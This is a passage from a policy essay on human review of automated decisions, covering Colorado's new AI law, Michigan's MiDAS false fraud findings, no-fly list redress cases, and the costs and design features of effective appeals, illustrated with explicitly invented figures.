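
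The experiments give this presumption some support. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, even a weak influence from the software tilted the overall result, and a rule limited to decisions made "solely" by software would not cover that influence. But the admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study barely reacted to the scores they saw, so it makes sense to let an employer show that its staff decide independently.

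It seems less wise to count a decision that differed from the software's output as evidence of human review, because that rewards an employer for overriding the software now and then, whether or not the override was any good. The managers who most often overruled the job test that Hoffman and colleagues studied would have had plenty of this evidence, and their hires left sooner.

### Objections from business and from advocates

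CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objects that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, criticizes the October draft more specifically for presuming influence when a reviewer had seen the output and the outcome agreed with it. A good reviewer and a good tool will often agree for independent reasons. On this view, the rule penalizes accuracy and gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

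The objection is right that agreement with the score doesn't prove influence. But as Staney describes the final version, seeing the score is enough to raise the presumption, so agreement may no longer be what triggers it. A company that can't rebut the presumption also faces a fairly light penalty. It has to send notices and consider requests for review, but this isn't a finding that it discriminated. For a careful employer, the main burden is likely to be the paperwork showing that it was careful.

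The Chamber also argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override, but the statute's definition of a proper review requires more than that. The Chamber's request for at least a year to comply after the final rules is easier to defend, since the state adopted the rules only six weeks before they were due to apply.

Advocates object that companies can still avoid responsibility. A lawyer for EPIC testified in October that many of the draft rules would let them do so. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Carmen Arroyo and Mary Louis got their cases before a judge because they could sue, but a Colorado tenant whose landlord ignores her request for a review can only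 complain to the state, which may not act.

Colorado's older privacy law also lets people opt out of some automated profiling, but it sets a different threshold for human involvement. A business must honour the opt-out if a human merely reviews the software's work, but can refuse if a human is more closely involved. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) warns that a decision could qualify under one law and not the other, which would leave the person without an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal.

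### Federal pressure on state laws

Colorado can't yet enforce its law. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's original AI law of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued, among other constitutional claims, that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to change what its chatbot Grok says (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The US Justice Department joined the suit, objecting that the law exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

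A judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law on April 27 at the request of both xAI and the state, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, but the pause carried over. The attorney general can't enforce the new law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). That deadline would be about December 17.

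The new law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk programmes and annual assessments that went with it, so the Justice Department's objection no longer seems to apply. A free-speech challenge to the remaining disclosure duties is possible but looks weaker, because a company can tell a tenant that a score affected her application without retraining an AI model. However, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the repealed version in July.

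Congress could override such laws, but as of mid-November 2026 there were only proposals to do so. The White House's nonbinding legislative framework of March 2026 calls for a single national standard to replace "unduly burdensome" state rules. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a draft bill released in June would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically. That wording would probably leave in place most rules about how employers and landlords use a score.

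Federal agencies have meanwhile retreated from enforcing disparate impact law. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and the employment regulator, the EEOC, then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. The order didn't change the statutes, so private suits such as Mobley's can continue, but few rejected applicants can pay for years of litigation. The rights to notice and review are not a substitute, because an applicant can learn everything about her own score without learning that the formula rejects people of her age or race far more often than others.

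### Which rights apply where

These laws give the least protection to people screened for security. Colorado's law excludes software for sanctions compliance, the kind of check that stopped Sergio Ramirez from buying a car, and the state's lawyers say the law doesn't apply to state or local government, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). No American law in the table gives a traveller on a federal watchlist, or a student whose visa the State Department revokes, a right to a human reviewer. Europe's passenger-data rules do require a person to check every match.

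| Law | Covers | Notice | Reasons | Correction | Human review | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Hiring, housing | If solely automated | If solely automated | Yes | If solely automated | 2018 |
| AI Act (EU) | Hiring, credit scores, border checks | Yes | Yes | No | Oversight only | December 2027 |
| Passenger-data law (EU) | Security | General notice | Mainly in court | Yes | Every match | 2018 |
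| ETIAS (EU) | Security | Yes | If refused | Yes | Before refusal, then appeal | Not yet started |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Hiring, housing | If solely automated | If solely automated | Yes | On request, if solely automated | February 2026 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Outside reports for hiring and housing | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1971 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Hiring, housing | Yes | Partly | Facts, not scores | If commercially reasonable | January 2027, enforcement on hold |
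| Privacy rules (California) | Hiring, housing | Yes | On request | Under general privacy law | Appeal or opt-out, often not in hiring | January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline, dismissal | Yes | Own data on request | No separate right | Before the decision | July 2027 |

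## Appeals in practice and what makes a review effective

A right to human review helps only the people who use it. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 500 applicants (the numbers here are invented). If 50 of them appeal and reviewers correct 60% of the mistakes they see, 30 people get a better result and 470 don't. Reviewers who caught every mistake would help only 20 more people. If 250 people appealed, reviewers who corrected 60% of the mistakes would help 150.

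### Where people drop out

An applicant has to get through several stages to benefit from an appeal. The table shows one way a group of 500 people could shrink to 30 and then to 10, again with invented numbers.

| Stage | Wrongly rejected people left |
|---|---|
| The software rejects them | 500 |
| They learn that it counted against them | 300 |
| They get reasons specific enough to answer | 150 |
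| They gather proof | 80 |
| They reach someone who can change the decision | 50 |
| They win | 30 |
| They win while the job or apartment is still open | 10 |

Applicants have got stuck at each of these stages. Derek Mobley couldn't find out whether software had rejected him, Mary Louis got neither an explanation of her score nor an appeal, and Carmen Arroyo's copies of a court certificate lacked the seal. Monica Douglas won, but didn't move in until about four months after the refusal.

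Because the losses compound, modest improvements at every stage can lead to many more corrected mistakes. In the table, 10% of wrongly rejected people reach a reviewer. If each of the four stages leading to a reviewer kept 80% of people, 41% would reach one, and reviewers would correct about 123 mistakes instead of 30.

Whether a successful appeal comes in time depends on the deadlines. In Colorado, a business can take 30 days to explain a refusal and another 45 to finish a review. If the refusal was for an apartment, someone else will usually have moved in by then. The American rule on outside background reports is better timed, because an employer must show the applicant the report before rejecting them.

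### Michigan's fraud findings

Organisations seldom review decisions that nobody appealed, but Michigan did after a scandal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to search employers' and claimants' records for signs of benefit fraud. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, MiDAS then sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to answer. Next, they received a letter charging them with fraud. They had 30 days to appeal before the state started taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

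Northern Express (2025) reported that a woman named Martin needed a year and a half to clear herself and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. While claiming benefits, she had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her income for the week. Her employer reported her actual weekly earnings. Because the figures differed, MiDAS classified her claim as fraudulent. Anyone who compared the figures over a few weeks would presumably have found that the totals matched.

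The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

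Together, these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, so for every case that went through an appeal, roughly nine wrong findings had gone unchallenged.

In most of these reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The finding of fraud was still a serious mistake, because it carried a penalty.

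Investigators may have helped, but the table doesn't establish that they cut the error rate in half, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, and the referred cases may have differed from the start. The investigators also left many mistakes in place. An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the agency's reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the problem was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

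A worker might earn $3,900 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as though they earned $300 every week, including the weeks they reported having no work. An investigator who accepted the average would wrongly confirm a finding of fraud. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed averaging, and that change dealt with more mistakes than the investigators had caught in those files.

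Another 15% of the reversals came from contacting the claimant and learning something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision and was already in the file. Claimants who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Reversal rates and error rates

The share of appeals that succeed is not the share of all decisions that are wrong, though people often quote it as if it were. In the opening example, 50 wrongly rejected people appeal and 30 of them win. The reversal rate is 30% if 50 rightly rejected people also appeal and lose, but only 3% if 950 do. In both cases, 5% of the 10,000 rejections were wrong. A high reversal rate could mean that the software is bad, or that only people with very good cases appeal.

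In Michigan, the appeals correctly indicated a high error rate. The state auditor found that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which implies a 92% error rate. An early review of some of the automated cases found a 93% error rate, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and which journalists and academics still repeat. Both rates were higher than the 85% that the agency found for automated cases after reviewing all the unappealed ones, and much higher than the 44% for cases that an investigator had handled.

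A reversal doesn't always show that the first decision was careless, since reviewers also make mistakes. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency pointed out that people often present facts at a hearing that the agency had never seen. Administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016, and some of those decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence the agency had.

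To estimate the real error rate, an organisation has to take a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed and look at them properly.

### Getting off the no-fly list

Travelers can complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) if US security checks have delayed them or kept them off a flight. For years it told them only that it had finished its review, not whether they were on a list. Thirteen people who couldn't fly sued. One of them, Stephen Persaud, took a five-day boat trip and a four-day train ride to get home for the birth of his second child. An FBI agent had told him the only way off the list was to "talk to us".

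In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown held that the procedure was unconstitutional. *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2014), the main ruling in *Latif v. Holder*, weighs the harm to the travellers and the risk of mistakes against the government's interest in security. Brown found the security interest compelling but the risk of error high. The government needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone, and a traveller who didn't know the accusation couldn't correct even a simple factual mistake. She cited Rahinah Ibrahim's case, in which the FBI agent's error lasted nine years.

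The government replied that travellers could always go to court. Brown answered that a court would see the same one-sided file and ask only whether it met the same low standard. Outside airports too, a second reviewer who gets only the first reviewer's file will tend to repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

After the ruling, the government took seven of the 13 off the list and gave the other six some explanation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Some of the seven may have come off because their circumstances had changed, but it is striking that more than half of the 13 came off once a judge had demanded reasons. Brown found in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2016) that the revised procedure satisfied "in principle most" of her requirements, and that the Constitution didn't entitle the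 travellers to a neutral fact-finder. An appeals court upheld the revised procedure in 2019.

The best figures on outcomes come from *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. It counts roughly 20,000 complaints to DHS TRIP from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. Most of the others had other causes, such as random selection for extra screening.

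| Outcome of the 289 watchlist complaints | People |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive list | 9 |

Of the 268 people who were actually on the watchlist, 36% came off it or moved down. That is a high rate for a list the government says it audits regularly, but it can't be the error rate of the whole list, for the reasons above. The 36% also includes people the government had some basis for listing at first, such as someone who later broke off contact with a suspect.

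Few people went further. Nine asked why they were on the no-fly list. By the end of the period, one had moved to a less restrictive list and the other eight were still waiting. One person appealed to the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), who makes the final decision, and lost. GAO found that the agencies had no overall time limits for any part of the process and recommended that they set some. By August 2025 they had carried out one of its 24 recommendations.

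### Removal without an explanation

Someone can also get off the no-fly list without ever learning why they were on it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, says that while he was in Sudan on business in 2009, FBI agents told him he was on the list and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused. He alleges that the United Arab Emirates later held him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case.

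In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Yonas Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List could continue. The government had promised not to put him back on the list based on "currently available information". The Court held that this promise wasn't enough to end the case, because he might be listed again if he repeated whatever had led to the first listing, such as attending a particular mosque. It didn't decide whether the government had been wrong to list him.

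Fahmi Moharam's case shows that this victory may do little for others. He is a US and Yemeni citizen who lives in the United States, while his wife, mother and four of his five children live in Yemen. The dates come from Judge Wilkins (2025), in *Moharam v. Transportation Security Administration*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | An airline refuses to fly him home, and he complains to DHS TRIP four days later |
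| February 2018 | DHS TRIP confirms that he is on the no-fly list |
| March 2018 | He asks why |
| February 2020 | He learns that the government has "concerns" about his activities in Yemen |
| June 2022 | The TSA decides that he should stay on the list |
| May 2024 | The government removes him, six weeks after the Fikre ruling |
| April 2025 | An appeals court dismisses his case because he is no longer on the list |

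Moharam's lawyer had a top-secret clearance, but the agency withheld the classified evidence from both of them and wouldn't say which activities it meant. Moharam swore that he had gone to Yemen to see his family and study religion, but he had to guess whether that addressed the agency's concern. The appeals court distinguished his case from Fikre's because Moharam had asked only for a ruling against the TSA's order and had said he wasn't seeking a declaration or an injunction.

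In April 2026 the same court ruled against Saad bin Khalid, leaving him on the list. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Opinion About the No Fly List* (2026), the government had told him it was concerned about his association with a terrorist organisation and about his candour in a 2012 FBI interview, when he was 16 or 17. That is more than Moharam was told, but an innocent person would still struggle to rebut the concern about candour without knowing which answer the agents had disbelieved.

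People can also lose work because of watchlists. Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, says the TSA refused him a credential he needed as a truck driver. An appeals court revived his lawsuit in August 2025, even though he was already off the no-fly list (Bloomberg Law, *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal*, 2025).

Lesser penalties can also go unexplained. Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* describes a lawsuit in which three people say they lost their fast-track status at airports after watching immigration agents at work. Two got it back without an explanation, one of them after a reporter asked about her. The government denies retaliating against anyone, and no court has tested the claims.

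### Disputing a background report

Companies that sell tenant and background reports don't routinely publish the outcomes of disputes. The nearest good evidence comes from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of credit reports, in which 1,001 people reviewed their reports with a researcher's help. Of these, 262 disputed something that could have affected their credit, and 206 of them got at least one change.

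A change to a report doesn't prove there was an error, because a company must also delete anything it can't verify. But the study suggests what happens when someone guides people through the early stages of an appeal. About a quarter of the participants found something worth disputing, and most of those got their reports changed. The figures may not apply to tenant reports. Eviction records contain fewer identifying details than loan accounts, so tenant reports probably contain more mistakes about identity. Those mistakes should also be easier to correct, at least for an applicant who can get the report.

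### What makes a review effective

The strongest evidence supports giving reviewers information that the system lacked. In the experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters who read a report on each candidate's interview chose better people than those who had only a résumé score. Some of Michigan's reversals came simply from contacting the claimant. The better bail judges also seem to have made more use of facts outside the score. An organisation that can make only one improvement should probably ask rejected people for their side and make sure someone reads it.

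Reviewers also need the authority to reverse the decision, which the people who received Louis's letter said they lacked. But authority alone can do harm. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study were free to overrule the job test, and those with the most overrides hired people who left sooner.

Asking reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the score should reduce anchoring. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The second opinion is therefore more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. This order helps most when the software performs poorly or the reviewer has information the software lacks.

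The case for giving reviewers enough time rests mainly on argument. It is hard to believe that an official who gave an answer on 734 foreign students within a day had considered each of them. But the hiring experiments described earlier didn't vary how much time people had, and the pathology study found that time pressure made errors more severe but not more frequent. Extra time without new information may only make a reviewer more confident.

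The evidence that reviewers should be independent of the first decision is only circumstantial. GAO describes an informal policy that gives agencies 10 days, when a listed person sues, to send any new information that could change that person's status. That may be why people who go to court sometimes come off the list quickly after years of trying without success. Reviewers inside a company also have divided loyalties. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues studied put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness. But nobody in these cases compared independent and internal reviewers on the same files, and an outsider may know less about the job or the building.

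Recording the reasons for decisions helps an organisation find mistakes that affect many people. Michigan's staff noted why they reversed each finding, so the agency could see that nearly three-quarters of the reversals had the same cause. Without that record, reviewers might have gone on correcting the same error one claimant at a time. Colorado's new law requires businesses to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), though a record containing only the words "reviewed and upheld" would be of little use.

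The last feature is an audit that plants known errors among the real files, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with a different birth date. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether staff notice. In hiring and housing, the support for this feature, too, is a good argument rather than direct evidence. Without planted errors, an employer can't know what share of mistakes its reviewers catch, and a reviewer who expects them has a reason to open the file.

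### One design in staff hours

Suppose the employer with 10,000 rejections combines these features. It sends everyone the main reasons and an easy way to reply, and 1,000 people appeal. Because the reasons are clear, 200 of the 500 wrongly rejected applicants are among them, instead of 50. A reviewer who didn't make the first decision reads each file and the applicant's reply, records a judgement, and only then sees the score. (All the numbers are again invented.)

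| Task | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
| Random sample of rejections nobody appealed | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Planted errors | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Second opinion when reviewer and score disagree | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 1,400 | | 675 |

Reviewing the appeals takes 675 hours, or about 40% of one full-time job. At $40 an hour, that costs $27,000, or $2.70 per rejection. If reviewers still correct 60% of the mistakes they see, 120 people get a better result, at about $225 each. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,000 files would correct 300 mistakes but take 5,000 hours, so each correction would cost nearly three times as much. Appeals cost less per correction because applicants help find the mistakes, which also means that appeals miss people who don't know they have a case.

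The sample would turn up only about four more mistakes, but its purpose is to estimate how many remain among people who did not appeal. An employer that wanted a precise estimate would need a larger sample. The planted errors give a rough measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%.

Reviewers will also let through some people whom the software was right to reject. If they do this in 5% of the other 800 appeals, they add 40 wrong reversals to the 120 correct ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on the job, since a warehouse could probably tolerate these errors but an airline hiring pilots could not.

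### Alternatives to individual review

Some mistakes are easier to prevent than to review. The simplest way is to drop the score, as SafeRent agreed to do for many voucher-holders. Landlords then have to judge the records themselves, so the result depends on whether their reading is any more careful than the automated scoring was. Dropping a score makes most sense when it hasn't been shown to predict the outcome that matters.

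An organisation can also bar particular inputs. A rule against counting arrests without a conviction would have let Mikhail Arroyo move in with his mother without anyone having to investigate his case, and a ban on averaged wages would have spared thousands of people in Michigan. These rules apply to everyone, including those who would never appeal. They can backfire when decision-makers guess at the information they can no longer see, as some employers seem to have done when "Ban the Box" laws hid criminal records. That risk is smaller when the barred input is wrong, like the wage averages, than when it is informative.

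When there are many more qualified applicants than places, a lottery can replace the ranking. Suppose 50 applicants meet the requirements for a job and the employer can interview five. A lottery gives each a 10% chance. Someone who enters 20 such lotteries has an 88% chance of at least one interview. If the employers all used the same ranking instead, someone it always placed sixth would get none. A lottery also costs almost nothing to run, and it gives those who lose no reason to think they were judged inadequate. But someone still has to decide who is qualified, and the lottery doesn't correct mistakes in that decision. The employer also loses any information in the ranking, which matters a lot if the top five really are much better than the other 45, but hardly at all if the differences are mostly noise.

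In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question the practice of using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions on those predictions. They examine eight prominent systems, including risk scores for defendants, and argue that all eight share the same flaws, which better design won't easily remove.

Several of these flaws appear in the cases above. A score may predict the wrong thing, such as rearrest when the landlord cares about rent. Developers train it on people who differ from the applicants it will be used on, because rejected tenants leave no payment record. Many life outcomes are hard to predict however much data a company has. Even an accurate prediction may not lead to the right decision: a tenant who is likely to fall behind might do fine with a later payment date. People also can't easily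 contest a claim about something that hasn't happened yet. Martin could show that she had reported her wages honestly, but no applicant can show that she will pay next year's rent. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems, and that the people subject to them shouldn't have to prove harm.

Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right, at least where a refusal would seriously harm the applicant. The broader argument is less convincing, because some developers could meet that burden. Workers hired with the help of the simple job test stayed longer, and a recruiter who rejects the test still has to guess who will stay. The argument also leaves out systems used to judge the past or the present, such as MiDAS, which was used to accuse people of something they had supposedly already done, and watchlist matching, which concerns who someone is.

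### AI for appellants and reviewers

Software could help people through the stages where they now drop out. A language model can find a mismatched birth date in a screening report, explain which right applies and draft the dispute in a few minutes. Chad Markey used AI coding tools to investigate how residency software might have treated his leaves of absence. Most applicants couldn't have done that a few years ago, although it was his emails to administrators that got him a hearing.

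Making it easier to appeal would increase the number of appeals. If the 1,000 appeals in the costed design became 3,000, they would take 1,500 hours at 30 minutes each, and the employer might cut each review to ten minutes. Weak cases would also be as well written as strong ones. The 200 people with a good case could then be worse off than before, unless reviewers relied on documents rather than on how well an appeal reads.

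Software could also check rejections before anyone appeals. Suppose a second program checked all 10,000 rejections for conflicting dates, misread grades or another person's records, and flagged 30% of the wrong rejections and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers would get 625 files. If they spent half an hour on each and caught 60% of the wrong rejections among them, they would correct 90 mistakes in about 313 hours. That is about three and a half hours per correction, compared with more than five and a half in the appeals-based design. Most of those 90 people might never have appealed.

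This would work only if the second program had different information or made different mistakes. When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so a checker built on the same kind of model could confirm the errors it was supposed to find. Reviewers might also come to assume that any decision it didn't flag was correct. It would quite reliably catch a conviction with the wrong birth date, but it couldn't find out that a bank had frozen the widow's account, so the employer or landlord would still have to ask her.
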